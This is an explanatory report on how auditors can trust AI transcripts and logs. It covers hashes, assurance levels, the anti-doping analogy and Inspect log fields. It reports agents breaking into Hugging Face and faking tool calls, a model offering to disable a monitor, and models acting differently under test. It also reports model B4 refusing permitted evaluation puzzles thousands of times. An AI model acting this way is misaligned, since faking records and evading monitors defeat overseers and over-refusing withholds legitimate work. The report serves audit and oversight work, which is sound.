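# Integrity and provenance of AI model outputs and logs given to independent auditors

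## What auditors receive and who could falsify it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it (the developer), by someone outside the company. Auditors, who may call themselves evaluators or assessors, check claims, such as that a model will not help with a cyberattack or that staff followed their published release procedure. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to make claims that evidence could refute, and recommended third-party audits and audit trails so that outsiders could try to refute them. Audits of the largest developers now take place, but auditors mostly work from records that the developer made, stored and often selected.

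Suppose a developer sends an auditor transcripts of 500 model runs and a table of scores that lists dangerous behavior in 2 of them. Each transcript records the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Because the auditor did not watch the runs, they could not tell from these files alone whether somebody had left out forty bad runs, tested a safer model or changed the count from 12 to 2.

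In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (models that act through software tools) on hacking tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries copied from a message board that the agents had set up among themselves. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they asked for data and OpenAI staff fetched it. The first batch was about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The much larger batch came only on the third visit, after the investigators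 had pointed out gaps. OpenAI told them that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no evidence of redaction, and anyone in their position could have said little more than that.

### What is in the folder

An audit artefact is any digital item that serves as evidence in an audit. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for answering concrete questions. It distinguishes static artefacts, such as a document recording design decisions, from dynamic ones produced by a running system, such as logs (a computer system's time-ordered records of events). A log deserves more trust than a document only if nobody could have altered it afterwards, but readers tend to trust logs more because a machine wrote them.

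The simplest artefact is the model's output. An auditor with access to the model can send it questions and record the answers, so at least the record is the auditor's own. Developers also share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI, for example, gave outside evaluators secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that the final checkpoint is not enough and that third parties should also be able to examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts during training, the reward signals and the datasets.

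In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. It also reports that Transluce sees only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions on Apollo come from Apollo's own announcement.) According to the terms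 quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

### Four properties of a record

Whether an auditor can trust a transcript depends on four separate questions, and a transcript can pass on three of them and fail on the fourth. Transcript 217 from the folder will serve as an example.

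A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since a stated moment. If an engineer opened record 217 in May and deleted a line in which the model offered to switch off a monitor, the file has no integrity as a record from April, even if the engineer's reason was innocent. Integrity doesn't show that a record was genuine at the stated moment, since a file that nobody has altered since Tuesday could have been forged on Monday.

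The Monday forgery fails on authenticity, which means that a record comes from its stated source and shows what happened there. Auditors usually test for this by finding a second record from a different writer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves certain emails before its AI agent sends them. For one email, the agent's log cites an approval, a separate authorization server logged that approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching attachment. Three systems wrote those entries, so the auditor can accept them. For another email, the agent logged only that a user had clicked "confirm" in its chat window, and the authorization server, whose log was complete for the period, had no record of an approval. The agent's entry might be accurate about the click,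 but it is not evidence of the approval that the firm's policy required.

Provenance is the documentation of which model, input, settings, machine and people produced a record. Transcript 217 could be genuine and unaltered but come from last month's checkpoint, running behind a safety filter that customers will never have. An auditor who applied its result to the product on sale would be wrong, even though nobody had lied.

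Completeness means that no relevant record is missing from the folder the developer handed over, so the auditor cannot judge it from number 217 alone. In Zhao's example, the agent's log contains no approval for one email, and the authorization server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Every remaining entry may be sound, but the auditor still cannot tell whether the email broke the rule. Zhao takes the distinction between sound entries and complete records from financial auditing, where the standard ISA 315 treats whether recorded events happened separately from whether every event was recorded.

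### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools bear on these questions, and people regularly credit both with more than they do.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and a reader can't tell from the values that the inputs differ by only one capital letter. An auditor who wrote down the hash of file 217 in April can compute it again in June, and if the values match, every bit of the file is the same.

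A developer who wanted to prepare an honest version and a doctored version with the same hash, and swap them later, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts (roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸), which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. Cruder checks, such as comparing file sizes, are much easier to fool. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports a verification company's measurements of public web pages, in which 298 pages changed between visits and 294 of those kept exactly the same size in bytes.

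A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. It does not show who made the file, whether its contents are true, or whether other files were left out of the folder. The source of the reference hash also matters. If the developer sends the folder and the hashes in one email, the hashes can reveal damage in transit but very little else, since anyone able to edit a transcript can also recompute its hash. *AuditWeave (2026)*, which describes a logging tool for AI-assisted work, states that whoever controls the tool's storage could in principle alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The tool's design also assumes that the system recorded events accurately in the first place.

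There is a duller failure which is easy to overlook. In the web-page measurements, 74 addresses had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, which was the point at which the measuring program stopped reading. The hash of such a file is correct and anyone can verify it, but it is evidence only about the first part of whatever was there. (Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to carry a statement of what it covers.)

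A digital signature shows who endorsed a file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file, or more often from its hash, and anybody with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key endorsed exactly that file. If transcript 217 is signed and later proves false, the developer cannot easily say that it came from somewhere else. But a developer can sign an invented transcript as easily as a real one, and can put last March's date on a file it signs today. A signature therefore gives strong protection against an outsider who tampers with the folder, but none against the owner of the key.

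### Who could corrupt a record

So the value of a hash or a signature depends on whom the auditor is worried about. There are at least six candidates.

The least sinister source of false records is a careless engineer. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation lacked a small part of the agent's activity, apparently in part because containers, the isolated software environments the agents worked in, had reset. An engineer can also export the wrong date range or label a run with the wrong model name. Such mistakes usually leave inconsistencies because nobody has altered the other records to match.

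A developer with something to hide would take the trouble to falsify evidence. It also has the most opportunity, since it can act at every stage. It can run an evaluation ten times and send the best result, edit a transcript afterwards, or fabricate one entirely. It holds the signing keys and often the only other copy of the records. A record outside its control, an employee who talks, or a test that the auditor repeats could expose it. Partly for this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and even bounties. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

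If the developer rents its computers, an administrator at the hosting company may also be able to read and rewrite anything on their disks. The host has a weaker motive to falsify records, though it might want to hide an outage or a breach of its own. The developer's signature does help here, provided the secret key is not on the same machine. An intruder with stolen administrator credentials can do much the same things as the administrator, and has an obvious reason to delete the entries that record the break-in. A copy that the developer sent elsewhere before the break-in would expose the deletion.

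Auditors can corrupt evidence as well. They may lose files, or misread so many that the effect is the same. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read and gave most of it to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing up a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers also admit that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future influenced judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A verifiable copy of the original transcripts is as useful to a developer facing an unfair accusation as it is to the auditor.

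The last party that could falsify this material is the model under test, which has no equivalent in a financial audit. The investigators estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they read contained tool calls faked by agents.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Not every audit needs to guard against all six. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. The levels rise with the auditor's time, access and freedom to choose what to examine.

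| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Problems in unsampled areas; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
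| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

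The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors begin to check for fraud as well as error. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, taken largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations. It can therefore catch careless mistakes and selective reporting of favourable results, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

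AAL-4, the level meant for that sceptic, calls for tamper-evident logging, which lets an auditor detect alteration, and hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which code and data it loaded. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They call this level infeasible today and recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, while calling the figures very uncertain, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two upper levels could cost several million dollars a year.

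### How hard a record is to forge

The AALs grade the whole audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the records, with a narrower question: who is the strongest adversary that could not have falsified this without detection? (They also grade who controls the auditor, and whether an AI auditor shares components with the system it audits. The lowest of the three grades is the grade of the audit.)

Grade 0 is an agent's own account of what it did. Grade 1 is a log controlled by the model's provider. The agent can no longer rewrite the record at will, but the provider can, and so can whoever operates or hosts the system. Grade 2 requires signed entries and a witness, an outside party that records the log's state so that later changes by the operator or provider can be detected. An entry that the provider invents before the witness sees it still goes undetected. Grade 3 closes that gap by producing the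 record inside attested hardware, where only known code can produce the signature. There is no higher grade, and all four fail if an attacker compromises the hardware's root of trust. The auditor uses the lowest grade among the records its conclusion depends on, however many of the others are better protected.

In most audits of a developer, the provider, the operator and the company under examination are the same company. Grade 1 evidence then protects the auditor from the model but not from the developer, so deep access can still yield weak evidence. Even if an auditor can read every log, inspect the model's internals and search the training data, the evidence remains at grade 1 if the developer could have altered or invented any of it without leaving a trace. More access makes forgery harder, because there are more records to keep consistent, but not impossible, and the auditor cannot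 measure how much harder it has become.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a numerical example of this, using a hypothetical agent that checks invoices. Its auditor is excellent, is appointed by a regulator and shares no AI components with the agent, but sees only the provider's logs. The auditor catches 86% of one kind of fault and 100% of another, but none of the cases where the operator has rewritten the log. That last result follows from their assumption that such a rewrite leaves no trace at grade 1, so the example illustrates the argument but does not test it. When they add records that the provider fabricated at the outset, every arrangement below grade 3 scores zero in the worst case.

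An auditor with access to the model can rerun an evaluation instead of trusting old transcripts. This is probably the best way available at present to check what a model can do, and AAL-2 calls for auditors to repeat a sample of the company's tests for this reason. Rerunning tests is less useful for establishing what happened on a particular day. To study the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues relied on the records OpenAI gave them. They could not query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and even with the model they could hardly have recreated a week in which some 1,200 agents were talking to one another.

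## How digital records differ from physical samples

Anti-doping officials also judge evidence that comes from the party they suspect. An athlete who has taken a banned drug has a strong incentive to supply someone else's urine. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Testing*, first adopted in 2003 and revised for January 2027, therefore sets out who must watch, who must sign and how much urine goes into each bottle. Much of this procedure would be worth copying in AI audits, but parts of it work only for physical samples, not for digital records such as transcripts.

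### From the athlete to the freezer

After an official notifies an athlete of a drug test, a chaperone keeps the athlete in sight until the test is over, because an athlete left alone for twenty minutes could fetch a hidden bag of clean urine. The athlete then chooses a collection vessel from several and checks that its seal is intact, which makes it harder for a dishonest official to plant a contaminated one.

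An official of the same gender watches the urine leave the athlete's body and may tell the athlete to remove any clothing that blocks the view. This is undignified, but it ties the urine to the athlete. If the official looked away for a moment, the sample sealed afterward might be someone else's urine.

Next the athlete picks a kit containing two bottles, A and B, and checks with the official that the code numbers match. The athlete pours at least 30 millilitres into B and at least 60 into A, then closes both while the official checks the seals. They keep a little urine back to measure its density, because an athlete can dilute a sample by drinking a lot of water. If the sample is too dilute, the athlete has to provide another, and all the samples go to the laboratory.

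Splitting the sample protects both the athlete and the laboratory. If a technician contaminates bottle A, or confuses it with another athlete's, the untouched bottle B should give a different result. An athlete who filled and sealed both bottles will struggle to argue that the laboratory added the drug. It matters that the athlete fills bottle B before anybody knows what is in bottle A.

The World Anti-Doping Agency requires each sample bottle to have a unique number, a tamper-evident seal and a security feature that exposes counterfeit equipment. The seals must last ten years, survive at −80°C and withstand at least three cycles of freezing and thawing. An accredited institution independent of the manufacturer must test them.

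The paperwork guards against less obvious cheating. The official records the bottle numbers, the time of sealing, the names and signatures of those present and any complaint the athlete has, and offers the athlete a copy. An official who later changed a number on the form could not change it on the athlete's copy. The laboratory's papers omit the athlete's name, so a technician who wanted to help or harm a particular athlete would not know which bottle to tamper with. A separate custody record lists where the bottles were and who had access to them. If the record has a gap, somebody could have swapped the sample during that time, and the authority that ordered the test may void it.

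Laboratory staff compare the numbers on the bottles, caps and forms and look for broken seals. They analyse bottle A and freeze bottle B. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Laboratories*, also revised for January 2027, an athlete whose A sample tests positive can ask for a test of B, and the authority handling the case can order one even if the athlete doesn't ask. The athlete and up to two representatives may watch the laboratory open the bottle, and an independent witness takes their place if they don't attend. If those watching refuse to sign because the seal or the number looks wrong, the laboratory has to stop and ask for instructions.

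The laboratory that tested bottle A normally tests bottle B too, so the second test guards well against a mix-up but less well against a fault in that laboratory's methods. Authorities can also store samples for up to ten years and have any laboratory they choose test them again for drugs that were already banned when the athlete gave the sample but that nobody could then detect.

### What changes when the evidence is a file

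An athlete's urine sample is perhaps 90 millilitres, and every test uses some of it up, so repeated testing leaves a physical trace. The laboratory must document each portion it takes, and the level in the bottle is a rough check on whether it has done so honestly. A developer who runs an evaluation ten times and hands over the best result has used up only computing time, and the auditor rarely sees how much was used.

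Physical samples also decay, while a digital transcript stays exactly the same as long as somebody keeps a readable copy. The World Anti-Doping Agency limits how long blood for an athlete's long-term medical profile can wait before analysis. Three times the average temperature in degrees Celsius, plus the number of hours between collection and analysis, must be below 85. This gives the laboratory just under 73 hours at 4°C and just under 40 at 15°C. A logger in the cool box records the temperature at least once a minute, so the laboratory can tell whether the blood is still fit to test.

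Digital records have that durability only once somebody saves them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence an AI system produces by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the processors running the model ranks first, because the system may overwrite it before it has finished answering a single request. The full text that the model received, including hidden instructions and any documents the software retrieved for it, ranks close behind and usually disappears with the request unless the software logs it. Some digital evidence therefore lasts for less time than an athlete takes to provide a sample, and nobody can collect it afterwards.

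The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data last longest, but the developer usually holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, as a result, the people an incident harms first can rarely get the evidence that would best explain it.

Someone can alter a transcript with a text editor, but to alter a urine sample they must open and close a numbered bottle without damaging its seal. Vela and Pellicer (2026) observe in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people can copy, move or alter digital evidence without leaving a perceptible trace, and that custody paperwork alone cannot guarantee that they have not. For example, a custody form could correctly list every engineer who opened a transcript without showing that one of them had deleted a line.

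An auditor with a trustworthy reference hash can detect a single changed character in a file within seconds, whereas someone inspecting a bottle has to judge the seal by eye. Chemists also don't expect bottles A and B to give identical readings. For a drug that the body also makes naturally, the laboratory checks that the reading from B is above the permitted limit and doesn't have to compare it with A's.

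A transcript is easier to fabricate than a urine sample because anyone can type one. An athlete who wants to cheat a drug test has to obtain real urine from a person, and a laboratory that doubts the source can order a DNA analysis. Statistical tests can sometimes distinguish one model's text from another's, but they are little help if the developer generated the false record with the same model being audited.

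Anti-doping laboratories also store their measurements in a database. The World Anti-Doping Agency requires software that blocks any change to a result unless it records who made the change, when and why, and keeps the original. If officials still distrust the database, they can thaw the stored sample and test it again, but an auditor of an AI model often has only the digital records.

### Which safeguards carry over

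Split custody also works for digital records, and copying makes it easy. Evaluation software could send each transcript to the auditor, or to a third party, as soon as the run ends. Timing matters as much as it does with bottle B in anti-doping tests. If the developer waits until June to copy a file from April, the file may have changed before the auditor receives it. Who holds the copy also matters. Anti-doping laboratories that store their data in the cloud must keep it in two separate data centres, which helps protect it against fire, but keeping two copies under a developer's control would not protect them from tampering by that developer.

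A hash and a signature can provide much of the protection of a numbered seal on a sample bottle, provided that the auditor keeps its own copy of the hash, as an athlete keeps a copy of the doping control form. The protection is weaker when the developer does all the jobs that anti-doping divides among four parties, as often happens in an AI audit. In anti-doping, one company makes the bottle, the athlete fills and seals it, an official watches, and a laboratory stores it.

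Auditors can also keep a reference copy of the model. Vela and Pellicer built a similar system for investigating computer break-ins, in which a machine-learning model sorts network traffic into normal activity and types of attack. They train and certify the model in one part of the system. In the other, investigators can run the certified copy on case evidence but cannot retrain it, and a hash check confirms that the copy is unchanged. An AI auditor could use a sealed checkpoint in the same way to show that the model examined in June was the one tested in April.

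A matching hash proves little about a model's quality. When Vela and Pellicer tried their system on a recording of real network traffic, it classified all the legitimate traffic as malicious. They found that their certification software always trained models to choose between two categories, whatever categories the training data contained. After they fixed this, the system recognised about 87% of the normal traffic. The earlier model would still have passed a hash check, because it was the certified model.

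Witnessing is much harder to transfer. The official in the toilet can see where the urine comes from. An auditor sitting beside an engineer sees text appear on a screen, and the screen would look the same if a different model were answering. The auditor can choose the questions and type them in, which at least prevents the developer from preparing the answers in advance, but cannot watch the computation. (Hardware attestation is an attempt to fill this gap.)

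Once a doping control official takes both bottles of an athlete's sample, the athlete no longer has access to them. But when an auditor copies a log, the developer still has its own copy, which it can edit and later present as the original. If the two versions differ, the files may not show which came first.

### Why a transcript cannot be retested

The most important difference is that a sample is a piece of the thing under test, while a transcript is a report of an event. If there was a steroid in the athlete's urine on the day of the race, some of it should still be in bottle B, and a chemist can test it years later for something nobody thought to look for at the time. Transcript 217 contains no piece of the model, so it is more like the official's notes than the bottle. An auditor can reread it with a new question in mind, but cannot measure anything the software did not record.

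A checkpoint is the closest digital equivalent of the bottle, but an auditor who runs it again produces a new event instead of re-examining the one on 14 April.

An auditor needs more than the model to repeat the original run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the output may also depend on how the software prepared the input, the settings and random seed, the documents and tools available at that moment, and the routing system that decides which model answers. For example, a developer may have saved the weights but changed the document store every day since.

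Even if an auditor has everything needed to rerun a model, the output may differ from the original, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of weighted options. If each token had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, a 1,000-token answer would match completely 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. The real odds depend on the text and the settings, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take a very different series of actions. Reusing the random seed helps, but small rounding differences between processors can still change which token is picked when the options are close.

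When repeating a run, auditors would usually look for the same behaviour rather than the same words. Suppose transcript 217 shows the model offering to switch off a monitor, which it does in 2% of runs. An auditor who repeats the run 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing the offer. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 149 runs, or about 3,000 if the behaviour occurs once in a thousand runs. These figures assume that the auditor has reproduced the original conditions. If a missing document had prompted the offer, the true rate in the replay might be zero, in which case more runs would not reproduce it.

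A successful replay would refute a developer's claim that its model never makes such offers, but it would not prove that transcript 217 was genuine, because a forger might have invented something that the model happens to do.

The other common obstacle is that the model has changed or is no longer available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier still has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm has logs and can reconstruct part of what happened. The regulator has transcripts and the version labels that the supplier reported, and then learns that the supplier has already updated the model. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but can draw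 only low-confidence conclusions about the cause.

An investigator who holds a copy of a suspect's hard disk can examine it again next year. The regulator has no such copy, and cannot even establish which model it would need. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a "missing forensic primitive", meaning a basic tool that investigators need and do not have. They name the tool model version attestation: a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. A version label is a poor substitute, because the supplier writes the label and can change the model behind it. (Their proposals remain untested on any collection of real investigations, as they acknowledge.)

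Even a perfect attestation would only identify the model. The auditor still couldn't run it if the developer had deleted the weights. The Hugging Face investigators were in a similar position, since OpenAI had locked away the main model. An auditor who may want to replay runs therefore needs both proof of which model was used and a promise from the developer to preserve it.

An AI audit also needs a rule for what a failed replay means. In anti-doping, if bottle B tests negative, the athlete's result is negative, even though the World Anti-Doping Agency accepts that the drug may have degraded in the freezer. The same rule would work badly in AI audits, because a developer could clear itself by updating the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that random variation can give a culprit plausible deniability. It would be safer to agree before the replay how many runs the auditor will make and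 what result would count against the transcript, and to treat a missing model as a gap in the evidence rather than an acquittal.

### The Volkswagen case

Keeping the physical object doesn't guarantee that a test will show how it behaves in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

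The regulators tested genuine cars of the kind that customers bought. Even if an inspector had picked two from a showroom, sealed their bonnets and escorted them to separate laboratories, both laboratories would have measured the emissions correctly and reached the same wrong conclusion about the cars in ordinary use. Custody procedures protect an object from interference, but the manufacturer had built the deception into these cars before anybody took custody of them.

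Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. An AI auditor can similarly question the product through an ordinary customer account, without announcing a test, and compare the answers with those from the checkpoint the developer supplied. The comparison could expose a safety filter applied only to auditors, or a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test.

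Volkswagen could not quickly withdraw the evidence against it, because hundreds of thousands of owners had the cars. AI auditors may not have such lasting evidence, because customers of a hosted AI model hold no copy of it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep them, but not necessarily the filters and instructions that the product used with the model.

### Samples and records compared

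| Property | Urine or blood sample | Transcript or log | What an AI auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the thing tested | A piece of it | A report of an event | Ask the developer to preserve the model as well as the records |
| Copying | Impossible; the athlete can only divide it | Perfect and unlimited | Obtain a copy before anyone knows whether it is embarrassing |
| Use | Each test uses some up | Reading uses up nothing, and neither does rerunning the test | Ask for records of every run, including the discarded ones |
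| Decay | Hours to years, depending on temperature | None once saved, but unsaved data may vanish within one request | Agree before the run what the software must save |
| Contamination | A dirty tube can ruin it | Copying adds nothing, but staff can mix up runs or labels | Compare labels with other records |
| Alteration | Somebody has to get past the seal | Easy, and invisible to the reader | Check the file against a hash held outside the developer |
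| Evidence of its source | DNA | Little that a forger could not imitate | Look for a second record from a different system |
| Witnessing | An official can watch the sample leave the body | A screen shows the output but not which model produced it | Choose and run some of the tests |
| Retesting | Another laboratory can test the same material | Needs the same model and conditions, and may still give a different result | Fix the number of reruns and the criteria beforehand |
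| Reaction to being tested | None in urine, though a car can react | A model may behave differently in a test | Test the product in ordinary use as well |

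## How an evaluation run is recorded

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect is a useful example of how such software keeps records because its documentation, *inspect_ai.log*, describes the log format field by field.

Inspect writes a log file for each test it runs. The file has a header, which describes the whole test, and a separate record for each attempt at each problem. Docent, Transluce's program for analysing transcripts, treats each of these records as one agent run.

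Suppose the developer made transcript 217 with Inspect, in a test where an agent has to repair a server that runs slowly partly because of its monitoring software. The table shows some of the fields, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for transcript 217 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `task`, `task_version` | Server repair, version 3 | Which test was this? |
| `model`, `model_base_url` | "model-5", usual address | Which model did the program ask for, and where? |
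| `model_generate_config` | Temperature 1, reasoning effort high | Which settings did the engineer request? |
| `revision` | Commit 7c1e09a, with uncommitted changes | Which code ran the test? |
| `packages` | Version numbers of Inspect and other software | Do any known bugs affect this log? |
| `started_at`, `completed_at` | 14 April, 09:12:40 and 09:31:05 UTC | When did the attempt take place? |
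| `messages` | 47 messages, starting with the system prompt and the task | What did the model read and write? |
| `events` | 23 model calls, 22 tool calls and others | What happened, and in what order? |
| `model_fallbacks` | None | Did a different model answer any of the calls? |
| `error_retries` | One lost connection | Did earlier tries at this problem fail? |
| `limit` | None | Did the program cut the attempt short? |
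| `scores` | Unsafe offer: yes | How did the scorer grade the attempt, and has anyone logged a correction? |

### From launch to stored file

When the engineer starts the run, Inspect first records the test, the model and the settings. The commit identifies a saved version of the test's code, but in this run somebody had edited the code after saving it, so the commit alone doesn't show what ran. The auditor should ask for the edits.

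The model entry is only the name that Inspect asked for, so it has the same weakness as any other version label. (Signed manifests, which a later section covers, address this problem.)

The recorded settings are also only those the engineer requested. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly the model chooses words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects requests that specify a temperature, so Inspect drops the setting and gives a warning, according to UK AISI's *Reasoning*. If the engineer doesn't specify how much reasoning the model should do, the provider's default applies, which is high for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5. Two logs could therefore both leave the reasoning setting blank even though the tests ran at different levels of effort. If somebody changes a setting during the run, Inspect keeps the original value and adds the new one, with the time and the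 person's name.

Inspect records an event each time it calls the model. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the event includes the messages sent, the tools available, the reply and any error. It also shows whether the reply came from a cache of earlier replies, in which case it doesn't count as a new observation.

These events are Inspect's own version of the exchange. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. This is enough to check that the connection works, but it is little help if strange behaviour begins in a later call that succeeds. The auditor therefore needs to ask the engineer to switch on full recording before the run.

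The reply may include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. Some providers return the full text, while others return a summary. According to AWS's *ReasoningContentBlock*, a block of reasoning on Amazon Bedrock contains either readable text or content that the model's provider has encrypted. If transcript 217 contained only a summary, the auditor could not rule out that the full reasoning gave a worse motive than a slow server for switching off the monitor.

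When the provider reports token counts, an auditor can use them to check whether the log contains the model's full reasoning. If the log lists 6,000 reasoning tokens but shows only 80 words of reasoning, those words are a summary or an extract. A count of zero suggests that the model did no reasoning, which can happen with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on easy prompts, even at high reasoning effort.

When the model generates a tool call, Inspect writes a tool event with the arguments and the result. If the test requires approval for tool calls, a separate event records the decision. If an approver changes a call before it runs, that event keeps both versions, so the auditor can distinguish the call the model generated from the call that ran.

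Inspect also logs the commands that run in the sandbox, the agent's isolated environment, but as of May 2026 it kept only 100 lines of their output. If the agent printed a 4,000-line file with a password on line 2,950, the sandbox event might not include the password, though the tool event might. Tool events record how much the software cut. The auditor can still see everything the model read if the software cut the tool's result before the model read it, but not if it cut the result afterwards.

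Attempts can also crash, for example because of a lost connection. Inspect can retry them, and it lists the errors that led to each retry. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries can distort the results, because problems that trigger a bug get more tries than others. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts, fails in 30% and crashes in 30%. One retry after each crash raises the success rate to 52%, and up to three retries raise it to 57%. The 57% figure is fairer if the network caused the crashes, but 40% is fairer if the agent caused them, for example by filling up the disk, because those crashes were failures. The auditor has to read the errors to find out what caused the crashes.

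At the end, a scorer, which may be a program or another model, grades the attempt. The log records the scorer's name and settings, but the auditor has to work out the scorer's version from the commit and the software versions. If the scorer is a model, the auditor also needs to know which version of that model was used.

Inspect saves finished attempts in batches, so a crash can leave some out of the log. It also keeps them in a separate database for three days, during which an engineer can recover them. A log can have the status "success" even if some attempts never finished. After a crash, the engineer can tell Inspect to abandon the attempts that were still running, and if every other attempt is present, Inspect can then mark the recovered log "success".

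### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI has shown that a score can be misleading without its transcript. It tested nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The agent could run commands and Python code, take programs apart and submit any number of flags. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded the length of text the model could handle or used 2.5 million tokens.

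The newest models from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. The researchers then read a selection of failed attempts, counted the messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, and searched for particular phrases.

About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered into the flag-submission tool. Over its 710 attempts, B4 called that tool 60,000 times, or about 85 times per attempt. These refusals counted as failures to solve the puzzle in the pass rate, although B4 had not tried to solve it.

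Three other models from the same developer used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Many of their remaining messages contained claims that the puzzle was impossible or requests for the user's help. The researchers set reasoning to "high" for every model that offered it, but the other developer's models used hardly any reasoning tokens. An auditor who saw only the settings would have assumed those models had reasoned at length.

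To find behaviour that a phrase search would miss, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether it contained a given statement. They had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but the answers were less reliable. Scanning 90 failed attempts cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because successful attempts tend to be shorter. The scans didn't cover the models' reasoning or tool calls, and the researchers only spot-checked the results.

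The study could not establish how many more puzzles B4 would have solved if it had tried. AISI made these records itself and had no reason to falsify them, so the study helps evaluators find mistakes rather than fraud. The study recommends that evaluators look for evidence against their own results and publish those checks alongside the scores.

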